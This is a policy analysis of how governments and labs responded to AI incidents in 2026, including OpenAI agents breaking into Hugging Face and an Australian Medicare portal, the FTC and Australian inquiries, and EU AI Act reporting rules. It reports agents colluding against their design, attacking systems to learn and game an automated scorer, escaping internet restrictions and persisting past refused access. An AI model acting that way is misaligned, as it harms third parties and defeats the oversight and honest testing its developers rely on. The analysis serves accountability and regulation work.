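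An order like this should be as narrow as the danger allows. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, so officials could have required something similar for all cybersecurity work and left the rest of the product running. Anthropic might have needed a day or two to set this up, and a full suspension would have been reasonable until then. Any such order should also exempt the staff who have to repair the model.

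The government should give the developer written reasons with the order and, within a few days, a hearing before someone who did not issue the order. It could keep details of the bypass secret but should publish a summary of its case. The order should state what the developer has to fix and expire after perhaps two weeks unless officials justify an extension. These requirements would not have delayed the 12 June shutdown, but Commerce would have had to defend it while the models were still offline.

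## The Hugging Face break-in: investigations and voluntary commitments

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. A US government order had taken Fable 5 offline a month earlier, but this time OpenAI shut down its model itself, and governments mostly asked questions.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to a few trusted partners, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. Both models were deployed only in the sense that they were being tested with access to real systems. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in public products.

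### What OpenAI knew, and when

The most detailed account of the dates comes from OpenAI, in a technical report that it published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to a hacking test; staff on call let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
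| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs an internal service that agents had taken over, then restarts the tests | OpenAI's security responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

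OpenAI had its first warning 46 days before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the problem in early July did not know what another team had seen in May. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level control of part of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data, and agents running on Sol copied a little of it into a public dataset. The known damage was to data and systems rather than people, so the case shows more about how governments respond to a serious warning than to serious harm.

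*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of what the agents were doing. Two of the investigators work for the evaluator METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had started looking for a way to cheat.

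Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected it to check whether they had solved the tasks honestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive.

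### Three kinds of inquiry

Journalists and officials have used the word "investigation" for several different things. A *causal inquiry* is meant to explain why an event happened, to help prevent similar ones. A *violation inquiry* examines whether anyone broke the law. A *policy inquiry* gathers information for people who write laws or plan the state's response.

These aims can conflict. An engineer is more likely to admit a mistake to someone who only wants to understand it than to someone who may use the admission in court. Many countries separate air-accident investigation from prosecution for this reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, private organisations did all the published work on causes, while governments focused on violations and policy.

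| Who inquired | Kind of inquiry | Who controlled the evidence | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with outside advisers | Causal | OpenAI | Report published 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research | Causal, limited to the agents' behaviour | OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact | Report published 26 August |
| Hugging Face | Causal, for its own systems | Hugging Face | Technical account published in late July |
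| Federal Trade Commission | Violation | The companies, until they comply with the agency's demands | No legal action announced by 4 November |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Policy | OpenAI, unless Congress compels it to produce documents | Opened in September |
| European Commission | Supervision, which could become a violation inquiry | The companies, subject to the Commission's powers | Had asked for more information by late November |
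| British government | Policy | Mostly the developers | Work announced 12 October |

#### The access OpenAI gave outsiders

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. This was far more material than any government is known to have had at the time. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

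But OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the material. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

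The outside review's limited scope was a more serious problem than the redactions. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. The review could therefore explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI had kept going after the warnings in May. A regulator would probably care most about why OpenAI kept going, and only OpenAI has published an answer.

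METR had asked for broader access in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also wants investigators to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Its own review of the break-in met only part of that standard.

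#### Why the company's account came first

OpenAI already held most of the evidence, and no American agency had the job of finding the causes of an AI accident. METR and Redwood began their work at OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its role. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI its demand for documents on 14 October, seven weeks after the two reports came out.

Officials could ask much better questions after reading the reports, but publishing first also let OpenAI decide which facts would frame the debate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Hugging Face's report was shorter but included technical evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's was almost all prose.

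OpenAI also says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way, partly because it can make the work harder for regulators and claimants to obtain. Courts sometimes reject claims that such work is confidential, but these disputes take time.

### The American inquiries

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation's legal basis is the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

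The break-in fits this law poorly. A practice is unfair under the Act if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The immediate victim in July was a company, and no consumer was using the prototype. Deception may be easier to prove, for example if a developer advertised safeguards that it did not have. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of security incidents, and a possible deception case would explain the request for the first two. Even a successful case might not lead to a fine, since the FTC can usually seek civil penalties only when a company has broken an existing order or a specific rule.

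Reports differ on when the FTC's probe began. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say "earlier this year", while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says "this summer". Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI's 21 July disclosure. A start in late June or early July would fit all three.

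An investigation that began before 21 July cannot have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure. But Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) attributes the FTC investigation to a series of incidents reported since July. Perhaps the FTC started with a general consumer inquiry and widened it as the incidents came out. If so, the break-in changed an existing investigation rather than prompting a new one.

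The demands of 14 October ran to more than 50 pages for each company. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Infobae, by 4 November the agency had announced neither legal action against OpenAI or Anthropic nor a date for the testimony. These demands have more force than a request for comment because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them.

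The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His point makes legal sense because it keeps responsibility with the companies, but it is doubtful as a description of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told the agents to solve hacking exercises, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The missing instructions would help to settle how much the two accounts differ, and the FTC is well placed to obtain them. OpenAI could be responsible on either account, because it built the test and had ignored earlier signs that the agents could escape from it.

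The FTC's probe also covers METR. It is unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or just wants its records. Either way, a company may hesitate to give METR the same access again if the material could end up in a case against the company. The FTC has good reason to want the evidence, but it could reduce this risk by seeking the underlying records from OpenAI and requesting the evaluators' notes only when it has to.

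#### The FBI, Congress and a private lawsuit

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what its agents had done, according to The Decoder. A prosecution looks difficult because American hacking law generally requires a person to have gained access intentionally, and OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until a week after it ended. Prosecutors would have an easier case against a company that saw such an attack under way and let it continue.

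In September, Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, Axios reported. Congressional inquiries can publicise evidence that a regulator would keep confidential, and they can examine whether the law is inadequate. They cannot fine a company or order it to change a test.

A public-interest law group also sued OpenAI on 29 September. Walker reports that the group accuses the company of an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm to the public. The lawsuit might produce documents that the August reports left out, though probably not quickly.

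### Testing before release and the White House Accord

The voluntary testing arrangement that President Trump had set up in June might not have helped with the prototype that led the attack. It was meant for models that developers were about to release, and OpenAI had no plan to release this one.

On 26 June, OpenAI restricted access to Sol at the government's request. That same day, agents in an OpenAI hacking test were taking over one of the company's internal services. Officials were limiting outside use of the model while a serious failure was developing within the company.

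On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Unlike the testing arrangement, these measures could in principle apply to research that never leads to a product. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Walker adds that its rules are similar to what the companies were already doing.

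The FTC confirmed its probe the next day, and *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) also notes the contrast. The two steps are compatible. If a company falsely advertises that it follows the accord, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. This would give a voluntary promise some legal force, but only if the company made the promise publicly and the FTC could find out that the company had broken it.

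A White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs has since ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed such notices in some cases. The order is the most useful American step so far, because officials can't respond to incidents they don't know about. It's unclear what penalty a company would face for not reporting.

### The European and British responses

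By late November the European Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It could ask without first deciding that OpenAI had done something wrong, and the answers could lead to a violation inquiry.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the EU's rules may not cover the internal prototype that OpenAI blames. This is probably because the AI Act excludes research models. Sol is a better starting point for the Commission because it was a commercial model and also took part in the intrusion. But Sol played a smaller part than the prototype, which the Commission would miss if it could examine only Sol.

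Britain's data regulator monitored the incident, a lighter step than a formal investigation. The government responded more broadly on 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to prepare for serious AI incidents. Tech.eu reports that ministers were exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI-related risks. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

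The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that these plans created no new power or duty. The criticism was fair, because exploring a change to a bill does not bind anyone, and a stronger bill of this kind would make likely victims defend themselves better without necessarily giving officials any control over the developer. Narayan also told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so the break-in could have happened even if the company had followed his advice.

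Planning how to respond to agents is still worthwhile. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours. A ministry would have needed a plan and a contact at the company to diagnose the attack, find the developer and issue an order in that time.

### Whether the laboratories' pauses were enough

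OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the prototype. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training.

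These pauses are the best evidence for leaving the response to the companies. OpenAI acted 81 days before the FTC sent it a demand for documents, and it could stop one prototype without taking a product away from millions of people, which the Fable 5 order did. OpenAI says the pause caused significant costs and delays. A government order in late July would have added little immediate protection if OpenAI had really stopped everything it said it had.

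Outsiders largely had to trust OpenAI on this. METR's review did not cover the measures OpenAI took afterwards, and no government was checking whether the training had stopped. OpenAI decided which models the pause covered and when its conditions for restarting had been met. It kept running smaller-scale training, and restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report.

In late September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done badly in safety tests. OpenAI had promised better isolation only a month earlier, so the second escape is a good reason to want someone else to check the safeguards before training resumes, even though the company's decision to stop when it found problems can be read as a sign that the system was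 working.

The decision of 27 June is stronger evidence against relying on voluntary restraint. OpenAI's staff had found agents behaving in a way the company had not intended, but let the test continue. A pause would have been most valuable then, before any outsider had been hurt. After 21 July, OpenAI had a much stronger reason to stop because it had a public scandal to contain.

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its agents' written reasoning, and says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but the company made it after improving the monitors with hindsight. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

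Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, sees OpenAI's report as evidence against letting companies monitor themselves. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes him asking for enforceable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that their leaders separately called for tighter rules on 30 November and cited their own pauses in support.

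Ferguson has said that AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That is a reasonable worry about a licensing system that only rich companies could afford, but a poor objection to making developers report break-ins and keep their logs, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues instead that stopping any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would move elsewhere. The author prefers a coordinated slowdown led by government. The 10% figure is a guess, and the argument is about the pace of the whole industry. A pause at one company can still stop that company's agents from attacking anyone, which was the urgent problem in July.

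So the pauses made an emergency shutdown order unnecessary in July, but they did not remove the need for compulsory reporting and inspection. Regulators could start with a rule that OpenAI has already adopted. For the most severe alerts, its staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the law required this and gave inspectors access to the alert records, they could check whether the company had followed the rule. The law would also need a deadline for telling victims and officials, because OpenAI's agents had also reached a Medicare portal in Australia, and the complaint there was that the government heard about it late.

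## The Medicare portal incident: from late notice to new law in Australia

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor, but his government responded with plans for an AI regulator, compulsory safety duties and possibly a new criminal offence. Some of Australia's choices were harder to judge because it was writing the new rules after being the victim of the incident.

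### What the agent accessed

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was testing internally, with access to real systems but without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, describes the task as finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it discovered how to make the portal's server run commands sent through the public interface, without an account or password.

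In the government's first statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese said that the agent had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. The government did not believe the agent had reached personal information, and had no evidence of a wider compromise at Services Australia, which runs the portal. Investigators were still checking whether the agent had affected other government systems.

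Later counts vary, mainly because people disagree about what qualifies as a breach. OpenAI's statement covers four systems, including the Medicare portal. The company's agents also took configuration data and logs from a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, and used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, they apparently obtained only public material. In early October OpenAI disclosed a fifth case, in which a model had collected non-public fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*.

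The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had been too generous in describing the agents' contact with the three other sites known in September as "entirely normal". OpenAI admits that its agents tried and failed to get past access controls when seeking the institute's data. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* cites an Australian report that hundreds of agents kept trying for almost a week.

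### Why the government heard so late

The most detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November, after a senator asked for them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, describes them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
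| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the server has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been told |
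| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

OpenAI's email came twelve weeks after the break-in. The company took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done and another four to tell Australia. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. Walayat Hussain, an AI researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), suggests a 72-hour deadline. The government would then have heard by about 15 August, still eight weeks after the break-in. It would have heard in June only if OpenAI had monitored its agents properly or the government's own systems had detected the intrusion.

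OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). But the delay did not produce a reliable account. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

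The Australian government's procedures were also poor. OpenAI sent its warning to a bad address, but Services Australia checked that inbox only once a day, and the warning then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Marles had met Altman in California in early September, about three weeks after the company learned of the break-in. Either side could have set up a much better channel beforehand.

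### Why nobody faced charges

In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences" and that he would seek urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. In early November the police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. They saw no need for further action at that stage.

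This statement does not mean the police examined OpenAI's conduct and found it lawful. As the victim, the government was the obvious party to report the crime. Officials may have decided a report was pointless, since government sources had told the broadcaster ABC in September that OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. But when a reporter asked Albanese on 10 November whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

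The main difficulty in prosecuting OpenAI would be intent. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by causing unauthorised access to restricted data if they intend to cause the access and know it is unauthorised. The offence does not require damage, and a defendant abroad can be liable for results in Australia. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI caused the access because it built the agent and connected it to the internet. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in, or to have known about it while it was happening.

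The agent's behaviour does not fill the gap. It kept going after the portal refused it. If a human hacker had done that, it would be good evidence of knowledge, but software is not a person and cannot commit a crime. The Code lets a court attribute the acts of a company's employees, officers and agents to the company, but "agent" there has its ordinary legal meaning of a person who acts for someone else, which excludes an AI agent.

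A prosecutor could instead try to find intent in the company as a whole. The Code allows this if, for example, senior managers permitted the offence or the corporate culture tolerated it. OpenAI had kept training and testing agents after its first warning in May. That looks careless, but it does not show that the company intended to enter an Australian government server. A conviction would be unlikely on the facts now public.

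Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said on 10 November that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is fair to a developer that has already seen its agents escape, but less fair to a business that bought an agent which then did something neither the business nor its supplier had seen before.

### The rapid review

Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to check whether OpenAI had broken the law and where existing laws and procedures fell short. Federal agencies then carried out the rapid review. Its 18 recommendations cover both AI companies and the government's computers.

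The best available list of the proposed duties on developers is second-hand, in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article. Developers would have to:

- maintain safety controls throughout the development and use of a model;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government of incidents quickly;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
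- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breached these duties, Information Age reports, and the existing AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Companies would have to report incidents by a fixed deadline, but the government has not said how much time they would have. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news digest compiled partly by AI, adds that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

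The recommendations for government may be more useful in the short term. Agencies would clarify when staff must pass on a warning, and would shut down or isolate systems that do not need an internet connection. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the responsible minister had already asked officials to move its data to a better-protected site. The recommended changes would also help against human hackers, and do not need a new law.

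The government accepted every recommendation, but some committed it only to considering changes. For example, the review recommended that agencies "consider options" for criminal reform, including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. The government has not yet adopted a detailed policy on either. Ministers planned to announce more about the national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them to parliament in 2027.

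#### What the incident changed

Australia was already moving towards regulation. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 had dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing law, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports. In July 2026, however, the government promised to legislate national AI standards. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, still wanted to work through "every relevant agency and regulator" rather than a single body, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

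The incident therefore cannot have prompted Australia's decision to legislate, but it probably shaped much of what the legislation will now contain. Hussain said in September that the planned standards concentrated on data centres and copyright and did not cover a foreign company's agent entering a government system. Within seven weeks the government had promised a dedicated regulator and compulsory incident reports.

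It is unclear whether Australia can staff this system. The AI Safety Institute has A$30 million over four years, whereas its British counterpart gets about A$120 million a year, according to Alastair MacGibbon, a former government cybersecurity adviser quoted by The Straits Times. On those figures, the British institute's annual funding is about 16 times larger. The Australian institute also had no statutory powers when the government created it. If it had too few staff, developers could comply with a duty to allow independent assessment and still go largely unexamined.

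### Testing the "failure to prevent" offence on the June facts

According to the recommendation quoted in Information Age, the offence would apply where a company "is responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct" and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not have to prove intent, only what the company had failed to do. A new offence should not apply to earlier conduct, so OpenAI would not face it over Medicare, but the June facts are still a good test of how it might work.

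The offence might not cover the incident that inspired it. Albanese said in September that there was "no evidence there's any harm been caused here", so the incident would fall outside the offence if "harmful conduct" means conduct that causes damage. Parliament could solve this by treating unauthorised access as harmful in itself, as the existing hacking offence in effect does.

#### Reasonable steps

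A prosecutor would probably start with the fact that OpenAI gave a model live internet access without some of its usual safeguards, and that nobody there noticed the break-in for almost two months. The company has since replaced live access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages, and says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent staff review. These measures were presumably possible in June, though a company's later improvements do not prove that it was careless before.

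OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no reason to expect an attack on a server, since it had given the model a harmless question about public spending rather than a hacking exercise. The warning in May weakens this argument but does not defeat it, because an agent that reaches the internet without permission has not necessarily attacked anyone.

OpenAI would find the lack of an effective alarm much harder to defend. It did not need to predict how an agent would misbehave to watch for commands running on someone else's server. If the reported week of attempts on the health institute came before the Medicare break-in, OpenAI also had several days to notice. The poor protection of the government's server does not excuse the break-in, though OpenAI could raise it in its defence.

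The law should also expect less of developers with fewer resources. A company the size of OpenAI can store copies of much of the web and keep staff on call all night, but a university group training a small model cannot. The planned standards could reduce the uncertainty by listing basic precautions for any test that gives a capable agent live internet access.

#### Who would have to prove it

Only the developer has the full training records, so it matters a great deal whether the company must prove that it took reasonable steps or the other side must prove that it didn't. The recommendation allows different designs.

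| Design | What the state must prove | What the company must prove | Effect on a case like Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of reasonable steps is part of the offence | Harmful conduct and the failure, both beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing | Prosecutors need internal records, probably from abroad |
| Reasonable steps are a defence | Harmful conduct, beyond reasonable doubt | That it took reasonable steps, on the balance of probabilities | OpenAI has to explain why no alarm worked |
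| Civil penalty for breaching a safety duty | The breach, on the balance of probabilities | Nothing | The regulator may not need to prove harm, but needs access to records |

The quoted wording is closest to the first design. Australia already uses the second for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery.

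The bribery model suits AI developers fairly well, since they know what they tested and what their monitors recorded. However, a careful company can be convicted under it because it kept poor records. That would be too harsh for a minor incident, so governments would do better to keep the criminal offence for grave harm and use civil penalties for cases like the Medicare portal incident.

The promised protection for companies that report promptly would also work better as a lower penalty than as full immunity. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it chose to search billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. A company that risks prosecution for whatever it finds may decide not to search. But full immunity would let a developer run a reckless test and escape all consequences by reporting it in time. A lower penalty would keep most of the incentive to search and report.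 OpenAI waited four weeks to report the break-in, so it would probably not have qualified.

### Legislating for the future instead of punishing the past

There were good reasons not to prosecute OpenAI. The damage was small, intent would have been very hard to prove, and the case might have taken years. It would also have relied largely on information OpenAI had volunteered, which could have discouraged other developers from coming forward. OpenAI has apologised and says it would support mandatory reporting, so a new law may achieve more than a trial.

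The government could have asked the police to investigate without committing anyone to a prosecution. An investigation might have established why OpenAI's first account was wrong about credentials, and whether existing offences already cover such conduct. Parliament will instead consider a new offence without a published legal analysis of the existing ones. Until the new law takes effect, a developer that behaves as OpenAI did faces little legal risk in Australian courts.

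The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. That is a good reason to withhold details of vulnerable servers, but a weak one for withholding the whole legal analysis. Hugging Face, a private company, published a technical account of its own break-in within weeks. Marles said the report "makes clear" that Australia has really good cybersecurity protections. Outsiders cannot check this, and it is an odd conclusion given that the government did not detect the intrusion.

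Ministers are also encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because they think this would give the authorities more "access and influence" over them. There is no direct evidence that the government spared OpenAI to protect investment. The small damage and the problem of intent are enough to explain the decision, and a government interested only in investment would be unlikely to have promised a regulator with significant penalties. Still, the same ministers were courting the company, deciding whether to report it to the police, and defending their own agencies' security.

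The Australian government may also have responded more strongly because it was the victim. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches that did far more damage, including one in 2022 that compromised the data of about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank. The Medicare incident exposed no known patient records, but it embarrassed the government and involved an institution that most Australians use. Many voters were already worried about AI. In a June poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% of respondents said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

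A strong response to a minor incident can be sensible if the next one could be much worse, and Albanese made roughly this argument in November. But ministers who want both investment from AI companies and a favourable report on their own agencies should not be the only ones to decide whether to call the police. The new regulator could make that decision instead, if parliament gives it enough independence and requires agencies to send it their incident records.

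## Laws that set out the response in advance

Australian ministers had conflicting interests when they decided how to treat OpenAI. A law can settle part of such a decision in advance by specifying who must report an event, who must respond, how soon, and what the responders may order. The EU's AI Act does this in the most detail. It has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones), but the rules for models give officials much more freedom.

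### High-risk systems: officials must act

In the imagined blackout of January 2028, an AI agent sends a wrong command to the electricity grid, and a patient dies at home when her ventilator stops. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to report the death within ten days after it or the electricity distributor finds out. The developer can file an incomplete report first. The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report.

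The authority has to act, but "appropriate" leaves it a lot of choice about how. The Act takes these measures from the EU's general law on product safety, which requires an authority to ensure that a product is withdrawn or recalled if it poses a serious risk that nothing less would remove. According to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *withdrawal* stops further supply of a system, whereas *recall* includes disabling it for organisations that already have it. Withdrawal alone would leave the distributor's agent running, so only a recall would protect future patients.

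Article 79 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system whenever it has "sufficient reason" to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country, and other governments then have three months to object. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

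If an engineer cancels an AI agent's command in time to prevent a serious incident, the developer has no duty to report the near miss, but an authority that hears of it from the engineer may still have to evaluate the agent.

The deadlines add up to more than five weeks: ten days for the report, seven for the first measures and 15 working days for a correction. Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation itself. The distributor could lawfully keep running the agent for all that time unless the authority's first measures stopped it.

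These duties also may not bind anyone yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the rules that define high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as running critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has little practical effect until the rules that identify those systems apply.

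Even after 2027, many agents will fall outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent is not necessarily a high-risk system, because that classification depends mostly on intended use. An agent sold for office work would not normally count as high-risk, even if it could do as much damage as one sold for operating the power grid.

### General-purpose models: the Commission may act

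Article 55 of the Act requires a developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that have signed it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists these as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face incident was much closer to a cybersecurity breach than to anything in the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

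After the Commission receives the report, it has no deadline or express duty to act on the model. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to ask the developer for documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission may then use Article 93 to ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks with the Commission, the Commission may make them binding.

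| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Required within 2, 10 or 15 days (Article 73) | Required without undue delay (Article 55); the Code adds deadlines |
| First official response | Required within 7 days (Article 73) | Optional |
| Evaluation | Required if there is sufficient reason to see a risk (Article 79) | Optional (Article 92) |
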